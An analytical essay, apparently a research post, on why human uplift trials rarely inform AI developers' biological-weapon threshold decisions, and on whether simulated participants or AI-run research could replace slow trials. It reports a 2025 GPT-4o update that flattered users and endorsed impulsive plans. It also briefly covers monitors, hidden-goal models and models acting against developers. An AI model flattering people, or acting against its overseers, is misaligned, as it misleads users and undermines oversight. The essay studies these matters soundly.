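A company about to release a model can't wait for every trial that might contradict its benchmark scores. The argument that this constraint hurts safety work more than capabilities work starts from how companies define their safety thresholds. Anthropic requires stricter safeguards, the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both definitions describe what a person could do with the model, so a score for the model alone can't show whether it meets them. By contrast, a team training a model to write better code can run the code through automatic tests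 after every change, without recruiting participants.

In the system card it published with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic distinguishes tests that rule a capability out from tests that rule it in. A model that fails a set of knowledge questions probably can't help a novice much, so quick tests can clear a weak model. Showing that a model has crossed a threshold is harder and typically takes an uplift trial. As models improve and pass the quick tests, companies should therefore need human trials more often.

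### Threshold decisions in 2025 and 2026

By 2026, Anthropic had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training produce known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

| Model | Judgement | Human evidence | Safeguards as a precaution? |
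|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | ASL-3 not ruled out | Controlled trial, 8 to 10 people per group, up to two days | Yes |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Treated as "High" in biology | No uplift trial listed; seven invited experts tested the model for 3 to 5 hours each | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | CB-1 treated as met, CB-2 not met | Seven chemists with the model and three without; five teams of three; six biologists paired with AI experts | Yes, for both thresholds |
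| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, September 2026 | CB-1 met, CB-2 not met "with some uncertainty" | Exercises with small groups of experts | Yes, the same as for Fable 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | CB-1 treated as met, CB-2 not met | None named in the summary, which compares the model with Mythos 5.1 | Yes, the same as for Fable 5 |

A controlled trial played the clearest part in the decision on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reports that participants' attack plans scored 25% on average with only the internet and 63% with the model, a ratio of 2.53. The company considered ratios up to 2.8 acceptable, but decided that this result was too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

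That was reasonable given the size of the trial. Anthropic reports both averages with a margin of plus or minus 13 points. If the margins are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. If they are standard errors, the interval is much wider.

The same trial could hardly have shown that the model was dangerous. Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was a ratio of 5, but with a control average of 25%, even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 4. Anthropic also gave an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the average scores, the trial could not have reached it either, because the largest possible difference was 0.75.

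Results from automated tests and expert reviews of Opus 4 were also concerning. It scored 0.83 on one of two long virology tasks, above Anthropic's 0.80 threshold for ruling a capability in. The trial also supported keeping ordinary safeguards, rather than stricter ones, for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which had a ratio of 1.70.

When Anthropic announced the stricter safeguards, it said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed them and might remove them if later tests showed that it didn't. Results from the eight-week laboratory trial with biology novices, who could use Opus 4 among other models, came out nine months later and were too imprecise to justify removing any safeguards. By June 2026, Anthropic was treating a model as strong as Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities unless there was compelling evidence to the contrary. Under that rule, the company needs a trial only to remove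 safeguards.

OpenAI relied on less evidence from human participants when it classified ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse and use software by itself, as meeting its threshold. OpenAI states that it had no definitive evidence that the model did so. Earlier models had been close to the threshold, and the company reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model over it. The seven experts thought the agent would help graduate students and researchers most, and that beginners would still need laboratory skills and judgement. An OpenAI staff member quoted in Fortune (2025) said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. OpenAI later classified GPT-5's reasoning model the same way, for much the same reason.

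### Small exercises for a harder judgement

Anthropic said it was much less clear whether Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-2 than it had been for earlier models. Each of the three human exercises for Mythos 5 was smaller than the 33-participant trial the company had run for Mythos Preview. In one, seven chemists used the model and three used only the internet. With groups that small, a 95% interval extends about 1.4 standard deviations either side of the estimate. The five teams in the biological exercise reported moderate to high uplift, but Anthropic describes no control group for them, and METR's first trial showed how wrong such impressions can be.

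The strongest sign of CB-2 capabilities came from an exercise in plant biology. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, were each paired with an expert in using language models and had 16 hours to design a strategy against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model made up for missing expertise.

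Six teams are too few to establish that. If all six were equally good, generalists would take the top two places 20% of the time (3 of the 15 possible pairs), so the result is compatible with specialists having no advantage. Specialists may also have had little advantage to begin with, since nobody did the task without the model. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but the exercise didn't test this.

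Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, mainly because it rarely produced new ideas and often failed to challenge flawed plans. It also gave less weight to strong results on short tests, because in its experience models do worse in real use. Discounting short tests is sensible in light of the medical trials, but in a safety decision it favours less caution. Anthropic still added safeguards. Fable 5, the version of the model for general use, routes advanced biology questions to a weaker model, and only vetted users can use Mythos 5's full biological capabilities.

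Later judgements relied partly on this one. Anthropic kept the same safeguards for Fable 5.1. It then judged that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2 (*System Card*, 2026). Outside evaluators, including Frontier Design and METR, tested Opus 5.5 before its release (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). Comparing a new model with an old one is quick, but errors in judging the old model can carry over to the new one.

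None of these developers waited for a slow trial. Their threshold definitions depend on human performance, but they based their decisions on exercises lasting hours or days, automated tests, and caution.

### What precaution costs

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* supports this approach in the case of Opus 4. Epoch found no strong evidence in existing tests that models enable amateurs to build biological weapons. But the tests made the risk plausible, so Epoch considers Anthropic's decision largely justified.

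Much of the burden of safeguards falls on people with legitimate questions. When Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 safeguards, it expected some false positives and moderate extra computing costs. The safeguards on Fable 5 were much broader. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi called the range of biology questions sent to a weaker model "sometimes comically" broad. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic reduced these blocks by about 85% in August 2026 but kept restrictions on fields such as virology and toxicology. If the company was right to remove them, most of the original blocks were unnecessary. If the Opus 5.5 safeguards impede an organization's biological research, it can apply for verified access, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), but applying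 takes time.

Whether a trial is worth running depends on this cost. In the earlier example with 76 novices per group, AI was equally likely to double the odds of success or to have no effect. Missing a real effect cost 10 units and adding safeguards unnecessarily cost 1. Suppose unnecessary safeguards cost $C$ instead. A company that always adds them loses $0.5C$ on average. One that adds them only if the trial is significant at the 0.20 threshold, which gives it a 65% chance of detecting a real effect, loses

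$$0.5 \times 0.20 \times C + 0.5 \times 0.35 \times 10 = 0.1C + 1.75.$$

Following the trial's result gives a lower average loss once $C$ is above about 4.4. If $C$ is 10, the trial reduces the average loss from 5 units to 2.75. These numbers leave out the cost of running the trial and any loss from waiting for it, but they show why safeguards can replace evidence only when they impose little burden.

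### When precaution is no longer an option

A company that runs a model on its own servers can add or remove a filter after release. It can't do this with an open-weight model, because anyone who has downloaded the model can run it without the filter. McCaslin and colleagues point out that open-weight releases are often irreversible. The only reliable precaution is to withhold the model, which has much greater downsides than adding a filter, so good evidence before release is more valuable.

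Precaution also fails when nobody has strong enough safeguards. Anthropic thinks that a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting the unprotected biological capabilities of Mythos 5 if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the model. The company was still developing protection against this. A trial showing that the model was above CB-2 would not have created that protection, although it might have persuaded the company to restrict the model further or delay it.

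Companies could also become unwilling to keep blocking the biology tasks that worry their safety teams. Many biologists want help with the same tasks, and blocking them withholds more useful help as models improve. The blogger thezvi later asked, in *Claude Opus 5*, why Fable 5 needed stricter biology filters than Opus 5, a model of roughly similar ability. A company whose only evidence comes from small exercises will find that question hard to answer.

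### What the rules require

Developers face little legal pressure to run human trials. According to Paskov and colleagues, the EU AI Act mandates evaluations of the most capable models, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report safety evaluations publicly. Companies can show that they comply with the EU Act by following its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. The code lists human uplift studies as one suitable evaluation method, alongside others such as question sets, benchmarks and adversarial testing by experts, so a developer can probably follow it without running a trial. The two state laws don't appear to mention uplift studies.

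SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk contains something like a control condition, because it excludes information that people can already find in a substantially similar form from sources other than AI models. A developer could use a trial with an internet-only control group to argue that this exclusion applies, but it could also make that argument without participants, by searching for the information.

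Reporting rules could make the existing small trials more useful. The reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues recommends that developers state which results would rule a capability in or out, and how long they had to interpret the results before release. It mainly covers benchmarks and gives only preliminary guidance on uplift studies. If Anthropic's trial of Opus 4 had closely followed the first recommendation, someone would probably have noticed that the upper limit was out of reach.

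### Fast human trials on the capabilities side

Companies that improve AI products also run randomized trials on people, often with far more participants. In an online experiment, or A/B test, a company randomly assigns some users to a new version of its product and compares their behavior with that of users of the old version. The company doesn't need a laboratory or recruitment, because the participants already use the product, and it can record ratings and return visits automatically.

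These experiments are very precise because they include so many people. If a million people use each version and about half give it a good rating, the 95% interval for the difference extends 0.14 percentage points either side. With 153 people in total, as in the biology laboratory trial, it would extend about 16 points. Capabilities work can therefore involve people and still be fast, as long as the outcome is something users do within minutes or days.

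A/B tests can miss sycophancy, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It began to withdraw the update three days later. In its review, OpenAI explained that automatic tests had looked good and that the small share of users who tried the new version in A/B tests had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the test results. None of the tests it used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy.

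A slower trial would have given OpenAI reason to doubt those numbers. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm chatbots' lead in user ratings shrank by more than half, while some people came to miss the chatbot more. Flattery might follow a similar pattern, but nobody ran such a trial on this update.

OpenAI didn't need weeks to find that its model was flattering users. Its testers had noticed something before the release, and users complained within days. An automatic test that counted how often the model agreed with bad ideas would probably have caught the problem. The case therefore supports measuring the right outcome more than it supports running longer trials, although a long trial would have been necessary to learn whether the flattery harmed anyone over time.

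The company could also undo its mistake quickly, as companies often can with product changes. A company can't measure the risk of biological weapons by releasing a model to a random half of its users and counting the attacks.

### Safety research without participants

Much safety research does not depend on human trials. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations, and they can test a method on a model they have trained to have a hidden goal. Researchers who build monitors can insert harmful actions into records of a model's work and count how many the monitor catches. Attempts to get around a model's safeguards often involve people, but one successful attempt is enough to prove that a weakness exists, so a randomized trial is not needed to show it.

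Companies rely heavily on this kind of evidence for the risk that a model acts against its developer's wishes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on assessments of models' behaviour and covert abilities, monitoring of their work, and sandboxes that restrict their access. It also lists reviews of proposed code changes as a safeguard. Where people do these reviews, the value of the safeguard depends on how often they notice a harmful change, which a trial could measure within days.

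Anthropic relies on evidence other than randomized trials even for its threshold for automated AI research, which partly concerns how much faster its staff work. The company asks whether a model could replace its researchers and engineers, or whether AI has dramatically accelerated progress. For Mythos 5, it relied mainly on its staff's experience with the model and on the trend in an index of benchmark scores. In his post on Opus 5, thezvi objects that the automatic tests of autonomy no longer distinguish between models and that the company is "going on vibes".

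A trial that randomly withheld the model from some of the staff's tasks would provide better evidence of how much the model speeds up their work. But Anthropic's researchers could well leave out the tasks they least want to do without AI, as developers did in METR's second trial.

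## Whether AI-run research could skip human trials

If AI systems did most of a company's research, how much AI speeds up the company's staff would matter less. The company would still need to know what novices, patients and voters do with its models, and a month-long trial would be a bigger delay if everything else took days. AI systems could respond by simulating the participants, doing all the other work in a trial, or concentrating on research that needs no participants.

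### Simulating an average effect

A simulated participant is a language model that researchers prompt or train to answer as a person would. In the simplest method, they give the model a profile, such as a 45-year-old woman with a college degree who votes Republican. They add the text that one group in an experiment would read and ask for her answer. They repeat this with many profiles, then do the same with the other group's text. The difference between the two groups' average answers is the simulated treatment effect.

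In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate 70 pre-registered survey experiments in the United States. Across 476 treatment effects, the simulated and actual effects correlated at 0.85. The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants, and in it GPT-4 was about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. Correlations were also high for studies that came out after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't simply have remembered those results.

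A correlation measures whether larger predicted effects go with larger actual ones, so doubling every prediction would not change it. GPT-4's predictions were about twice the size of the real effects, according to Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology. The method is therefore better for choosing between two messages than for deciding whether the better one is worth sending. Correlations were lower in 15 megastudies, which each compare many interventions at once. Combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone.

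Simulations also find effects that may not exist. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) reran 156 psychological experiments with three models in place of the participants. The models reproduced 73 to 81% of the main effects and 46 to 63% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. But in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) point out that the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. On topics such as race and gender, the share of main effects reproduced fell from 77% to 42%.

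Suppose an AI system simulates 100 experiments, half of which test a real effect. At the highest of those rates, the simulation would produce significant results in about 41 of the 50 experiments with a real effect and about 42 of the 50 without one. A significant result would then be no evidence of an effect. The problem is probably less severe than this, because some effects that weren't significant in people may still be real. But significance is still a poor test for simulations, since researchers can easily add simulated participants until even a tiny bias becomes significant.

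Trials of AI often measure people's behaviour, whereas survey experiments mostly measure their answers to questions. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, tested how well models predict the results of experiments that measure behaviour in everyday settings. *The AI interviewer* puts the models' accuracy at about 78% across 276 experiments. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often always guessing the most common result would be right.

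### Simulating a particular person

A model can predict an average effect without being able to predict how any one person will respond. To simulate individuals, researchers give the model a person's earlier survey answers or an interview transcript and then ask it new questions. They often call the result a digital twin.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI system interview 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. The same people answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, and did so again two weeks later. The paper's latest version uses Claude Opus 5.5 for the simulations.

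| Source of the predicted answers | Match with people's first answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Simulation from a demographic profile | 60.4% |
| Simulation from survey answers | 69.3% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from both | 72.8% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

An earlier version reported simulations that were 85% as accurate as the people themselves, calculated as the simulation's accuracy divided by people's agreement with their own earlier answers. On the same scale, the best simulation in the table reaches $72.8/79.5 \approx 92\%$, but giving everyone the most common answer reaches 75%, so most of a high score requires no knowledge of the individual.

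The simulations did worse on choices than on opinions. Participants also played five economic games for real money, including one where they decided how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed simulations were off by 0.29 on average, while predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Compared with people, simulated players stayed closer to the choice that earns the most.

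Park and colleagues also ran five experiments on both people and simulations. The simulated effects were in nearly the right order (a correlation of 0.92) but too large, typically by a factor of 4.9 when the simulations were built from interviews and surveys, and 8.2 when they were built from demographic profiles. GPT-4's effects in the survey experiments were too large by a factor of about two, so researchers can't correct every simulated effect by dividing it by the same number.

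Researchers who planned a trial using simulations that exaggerate effects this much would recruit far too few people. To detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations with 80% power, they need about 390 people per group. If a simulation showed the effect as 0.98, they would recruit 17 per group, and the trial would have about a 9% chance of detecting the true effect.

The broadest test of digital twins gave weaker results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of people who had already answered over 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies with both the people and their twins. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.20. The twins' answers varied less than the people's for 154 of the outcomes.

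The researchers also scored accuracy as 1 minus the average error, with error measured as a share of the answer scale. The twins scored 0.748, simulations from demographic profiles 0.746, and random answers 0.629. The extra questions therefore barely improved accuracy, though they helped somewhat in telling people apart. The twins' average answers typically differed from people's averages by 0.35 standard deviations, about the error of a survey with ten respondents.

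Park and colleagues found that their best simulations matched the individual more often than they matched a generic simulation, whereas Peng's twins were closer to the generic one. Newer models may explain part of the gap between the two studies, though Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro without better results overall. The gap may also arise because Peng's studies covered more unusual questions, such as how creative an idea is, while many of Park's target questions resembled those in the interviews and surveys.

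### Accuracy is not enough

Binz and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) a model called Centaur on data from psychology experiments. They claim it can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". To support this, they tested Centaur on participants and experiments left out of its training data, and it predicted the responses in both cases.

Hullman and colleagues argue that such tests can't justify replacing participants. Even a very accurate model can give the wrong treatment effect if its errors differ between the groups. Suppose 50% of a control group and 55% of a group that talked to a chatbot support a policy, and a model predicts 90% of the answers correctly in each group. In the control group its mistakes cancel out, but in the chatbot group it wrongly counts 8% of people as supporters and 2% as opponents. It therefore predicts 61% support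 in that group and an effect of 11 points, more than twice the true effect of 5 points.

Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which labels were 90% accurate, but a nominal 95% confidence interval contained the true value only about 40% of the time. To skip a human trial, researchers would have to show that such errors don't distort the comparison they care about. For a new experiment, they would generally need the human answers they were trying to do without.

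Centaur also did worse than GPT when Peng and colleagues used it as the basis for twins. They caution that the reason could be the weaker Llama model underneath it or the way they formatted the questions. The result gives reason to be wary of broad claims about Centaur, but Peng and colleagues didn't test it on the tasks it was trained for.

More human data could still improve simulations. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. The strongest model's predictions were 36% more aligned with the distribution of people's answers in studies outside its training data. Such training helps most when the next experiment resembles the earlier ones.

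### Known experiments and new technology

In a classic experiment on default effects, in which people tend to keep whatever option someone has preselected, Peng's twins showed a strong effect. They did not in a new experiment on the same tendency, probably because the classic experiment and its result appear in the models' training data.

Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies that compared language models with human participants. Only one, by Hewitt and colleagues, compared the models' predictions on new scenarios with human predictions. In an early test of ChatGPT, Lehr et al. (2024) found little success with highly novel data, and Stanford (2025) reports that simulations still generalized poorly to new settings. GPT-4's success with unpublished survey experiments is a counterexample, but those experiments had a familiar form, in which someone reads a short text and answers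 a question about it.

A trial of a new AI model is unusually hard to simulate, because nobody has used the model yet. The known biases of simulated participants also matter more here than in most fields. Peng's twins tended to know facts that their human counterparts didn't and to see technology as safe and under control, and they were more accepting of hiring by algorithm. Simulated participants with those traits would probably use an AI assistant too well and trust it too readily. This fits the UK medical trial, in which simulated patients did far better with chatbots than people did.

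Simulation doesn't help measure manual skill. A language model can describe how a novice might contaminate a cell culture, but it can't show how often novices do so, which was a large part of the question in the biology laboratory trial.

### A few real answers and many simulated ones

Researchers can get round the bias if they have some real participants. They simulate a large number of people, and also simulate each real participant in the condition that person was assigned to. In a method called prediction-powered inference, they combine the results:

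$$\hat{\tau} = R + \lambda\,(S_{\text{many}} - S_{\text{same}}).$$

$R$ is the effect among the real participants, $S_{\text{same}}$ is the effect among simulations of those same participants, and $S_{\text{many}}$ is the effect in the large simulated sample. The weight $\lambda$ ranges from 0 (no use of the simulations) to 1 (full use).

In the earlier example, 40 data analysts saved an average of 20 minutes with an AI assistant. Suppose the company simulates these 40 analysts and finds a saving of 38 minutes, then simulates another 10,000 and finds 35. With full weight, the estimate is

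$$20 + (35 - 38) = 17 \text{ minutes}.$$

The simulations greatly exaggerate the benefit, but the exaggeration is in both simulated figures and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining 3-minute difference suggests that the random assignment happened to put slightly faster analysts in the AI group, so the company lowers its estimate.

The gain in precision depends on the correlation $r$ between real and simulated times within each group. With many simulations and the best choice of $\lambda$, the standard error is multiplied by $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$. If $r$ is 0.8, the standard error falls from 9.5 minutes to 5.7, as if the company had tested 111 analysts instead of 40. If $r$ is 0.2, the average for Peng's twins, it falls only to 9.3, the equivalent of about two extra analysts. Giving poor simulations full weight can make the estimate less precise than leaving them out.

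The method requires the real participants to be a random sample of the population that the simulations represent, so the company can't use data from its 40 analysts to correct simulations of lawyers. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) shows when several estimators of this kind improve precision, and offers software that helps researchers divide a budget between human participants and simulations.

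Simpler predictions may work as well as AI simulations. In Park's study, a conventional statistical model trained on other participants' answers matched 72.6% of survey answers, almost the same share as the best Claude simulation. Claude didn't need those answers, which is an advantage when a question is new. But if researchers already have a good test of the participants' skill, adjusting for their scores may remove most of the variation that a simulation could explain.

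Prediction-powered inference reduces the number of participants a trial needs, but not the time each one needs. If predicted and real outcomes had a correlation of 0.8, an eight-week laboratory trial would need about a third as many novices but would still take eight weeks. Researchers also can't reuse the real outcomes from last year's trial, because those participants used last year's model.

### Early outcomes instead of late ones

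To shorten the fieldwork, researchers need a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that can replace the final one if they know from older trials how the two relate.

Suppose half of the novices who reached a laboratory milestone in earlier trials went on to finish the task. In a new trial, 30% of the control group and 46% of the AI group reach the milestone. The researchers end the trial there and predict that 15% and 23% would have finished, an effect of 8 percentage points.

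That prediction is right only if AI affects finishing solely by getting more people to the milestone, and if the old relationship between reaching the milestone and finishing still holds for people who use the new model. Both assumptions could easily fail. The additional people who reach the milestone with AI may be weaker novices, and if only a quarter of them finish, the true effect would be $16 \times 0.25 = 4$ points. AI could also help people after the milestone, which would make the prediction too low.

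Persuasion researchers have some of the data they would need to use immediate effects as a surrogate for lasting ones. In the 2025 UK trials, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. If the same share held for a new model that moved opinions by 10 points, about 4 points would remain. But a model that persuades with false claims might lose more of its effect as people discover the truth, and researchers could not detect this from the immediate ratings. They would need to run an occasional long trial to check whether the share had changed.

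### AI systems that run the trial

AI systems can do the researchers' work without replacing the participants. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025), first released as *Virtuous Machines*, describes a system that produced three psychology studies, from hypothesis to manuscript. The system averaged 17 hours of processing per study, including continuous coding sessions of more than eight hours.

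| Stage | Done by the AI system | Done by people |
|---|---|---|
| Question and design | Chose hypotheses, calculated sample sizes, wrote the pre-registration | Specified which tasks and questionnaires it could use |
| Materials | None | Supplied a finished online experiment |
| Ethics review | None | Obtained a committee's approval |
| Recruitment | Wrote the settings for the recruitment website Prolific | Checked the settings and launched the study |
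| Fieldwork | None | 288 people took part, and two experimenters monitored their messages |
| Analysis and writing | Cleaned and analysed the data, made figures, wrote and reviewed the paper | Not required |

The system therefore shortened design, analysis and writing, which are mostly labour. It could have launched the study by itself, but the researchers chose to check it first. They also made the fieldwork easy by choosing tasks that people can do online. Computing cost about $114 per study. In the study that collected new data, paying participants cost about $4,500, almost 98% of the combined cost.

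The three studies all used the same participants, so they were not fully independent. The system calculated that the third study needed 566 people, but only 277 had usable data. All three studies mainly reported finding no meaningful relationship, and a smaller sample is more likely to miss one. Several of the researchers work for the company that owns the system. The researchers acknowledge that the system is limited in conceptual nuance and theoretical interpretation.

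Newer systems repeat the cycle of experiment and analysis. *auto-psych* (2026) describes one that published experiments online and triggered recruitment itself, with 40 participants per round. Each person spent about 3.5 minutes on the task and earned $1, so a round used about 2.3 hours of participants' time. The eight-week laboratory trial could have used up to 156 hours for each of its 153 novices, or roughly 10,000 times as much in total.

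In *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026), each cycle included two experiments, one proposed for each of two competing theories. Participants typically finished in 6 to 8 minutes. The studies ran under a Princeton University ethics protocol with a broad title about understanding and estimating cognitive processes. If a committee approves a class of low-risk experiments in advance, an AI system doesn't have to wait for a new review in every cycle. A committee is much less likely to give advance approval for trials about biological weapons or emotional dependence.

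*AI4Research* (2025), a survey of AI in science, mentions an online trial with 1,193 participants in which AI managed recruitment, random assignment, the treatment and data collection. The trial replicated eight classical hypotheses. This is good evidence that AI can run a trial, but replicating known findings doesn't test whether it can design a trial for a new question.

Fast cycles also produce more false positives. If an AI system tests 20 ideas that have no real effect, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%, so it needs to confirm its best idea with new participants. *auto-psych* did not exclude people who had been in previous studies, which is convenient, but some of them may have already practised a similar task.

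Automation would also speed up a slow trial. The laboratory trial of biology novices took 236 days, with 56 days of fieldwork and another 180 days until publication. If AI had reduced those 180 days to two weeks, the results would have come out after 70 days, about 3.4 times as fast. The review of publication risks might have prevented that, and even if the results had been published immediately, they would have taken the 56 days of fieldwork.

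AI could also take over some of the fieldwork. The AI interviewer in Park's study conducted about 2,100 hours of interviews, and in pilot tests its transcripts were as useful for prediction as those of trained human interviewers. It can talk to many people at once, so recruitment becomes the main limit. But each person still needed two hours for the interview, and the researchers had to wait two weeks before repeating the survey questions.

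### Research that needs no users

AI systems that improve other AI systems may not need human participants, because they can change a training method, train a model and score it on a benchmark. Wehr and colleagues cite an earlier system that took machine learning research from an idea to a manuscript, and one of its papers passed peer review for a workshop. If an agent can finish a programming task alone, AI progress doesn't depend on whether a human developer would have been 19% slower with its help.

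AI-run research removes one reason for trials like METR's, but only for work that AI does without people. As long as staff choose the experiments or check the code, the time this takes affects the pace of research. AI-run research also does not show how AI affects people outside the company, such as whether voters change their minds, patients follow correct advice or users become dependent on a chatbot.

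The need for human participants in research on AI misuse depends on whether AI can carry out the attack alone. It may be able to carry out a cyberattack alone, but not a biological attack. That could change if attackers got access to laboratories that AI systems can operate.

### How much slow trials would delay AI-run research

Some questions will therefore still need people, and a common argument is that these slow steps would limit how fast AI-run research can go. Let $h$ be the share of a project's elapsed time that human trials take today, and let the rest of the work become $s$ times as fast. A project that used to take 1 unit of time now takes $h + (1-h)/s$, so the overall speedup is

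$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}.$$

If trials take 20% of a project's time and everything else becomes 10 times as fast, the project takes $0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28$ of its original time. It is about 3.6 times as fast, and the trials take up 71% of the new total.

| Share of time in trials | Rest 2 times as fast | Rest 10 times as fast | Rest 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
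| 20% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

If trials take 20% of a project's time, the project can never become more than 5 times as fast, however much AI speeds up the other work. Shortening the trials raises this limit. If automation made them 3.4 times as fast, as in the laboratory example, the overall speedup in the middle of the table would rise from 3.6 to about 7.2.

Other steps can be slow too. Suppose another 30% of the time goes to training runs that AI can't speed up. The project then takes $0.2 + 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.55$ of its original time with trials and 0.35 without them. Without trials, the project would be only 2.9 times as fast as it was originally, compared with 12.5 times if AI sped up the training runs too.

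Nobody has measured $s$ for a whole AI research programme in a randomized trial, and the evidence from 2026 covers only parts of the work. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. One agent could reproduce all the results in a benchmark of published papers, while people who worked with an agent were about twice as fast. The median technical worker in METR's survey reported producing at most twice as much value with AI, which is probably an overestimate.

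If $s$ were 2, trials that take 20% of the time and can't be sped up would reduce the programme's overall speedup from 2 to 1.7, a modest loss. Trials become a serious bottleneck only when AI does most of the other work quickly, so evidence that they cause little delay today doesn't refute the bottleneck argument.

### Whether anyone would wait

The formula assumes that research stops during each trial. A company might need 80 days to develop a model and then 20 days for a trial. If AI makes development 10 times as fast, it takes 8 days. A company that waits for each trial to end then produces a model every 28 days. If it starts the next model immediately instead, the trials don't slow it down, and it produces one every 8 days.

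But the results then arrive much later relative to model development. Before the speedup, the company would have learned a trial's result a quarter of the way through developing the next model. After it, the company would have finished two newer models and started on a third by the time the result arrived. Running more trials in parallel would give it a result for every model, but each result would still arrive 20 days after that model was finished.

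Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, so that decision has to wait for the trial to end. This doesn't constrain most research inside the company, because the company can hold back a public release while its AI systems use the new model to develop the next one. Any danger from using the model internally would then begin before the trial ended.

Developers' past behaviour suggests that they wouldn't wait for human trials unless they had to. In the threshold decisions of 2025 and 2026, they relied on short exercises, automated tests and precautionary safeguards, and the laws described earlier don't appear to require uplift trials. Slow trials already take up almost none of these companies' time. The bottleneck argument is therefore a poor way to predict how fast AI-run research will go. It is more useful for estimating how much a company would slow down if it chose to gather human evidence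 before each new model, or if a regulator required it to.

Paskov and colleagues suggest that when a question changes faster than any study can answer it, decision-makers should combine trial results with forecasts, scenario analysis and methods for decisions under deep uncertainty. AI systems could produce those forecasts quickly. In Vivalt's test, GPT-6 Astra's direct forecasts of economics studies were only slightly too large. The simulations of individual people exaggerated much more, although they were tested on different experiments. But someone has to keep checking such forecasts against new trials, especially trials of new kinds of AI. A company could do this without running a trial of every model. For example, it could choose one model in five at random for a trial and publish the forecast before the participants begin.
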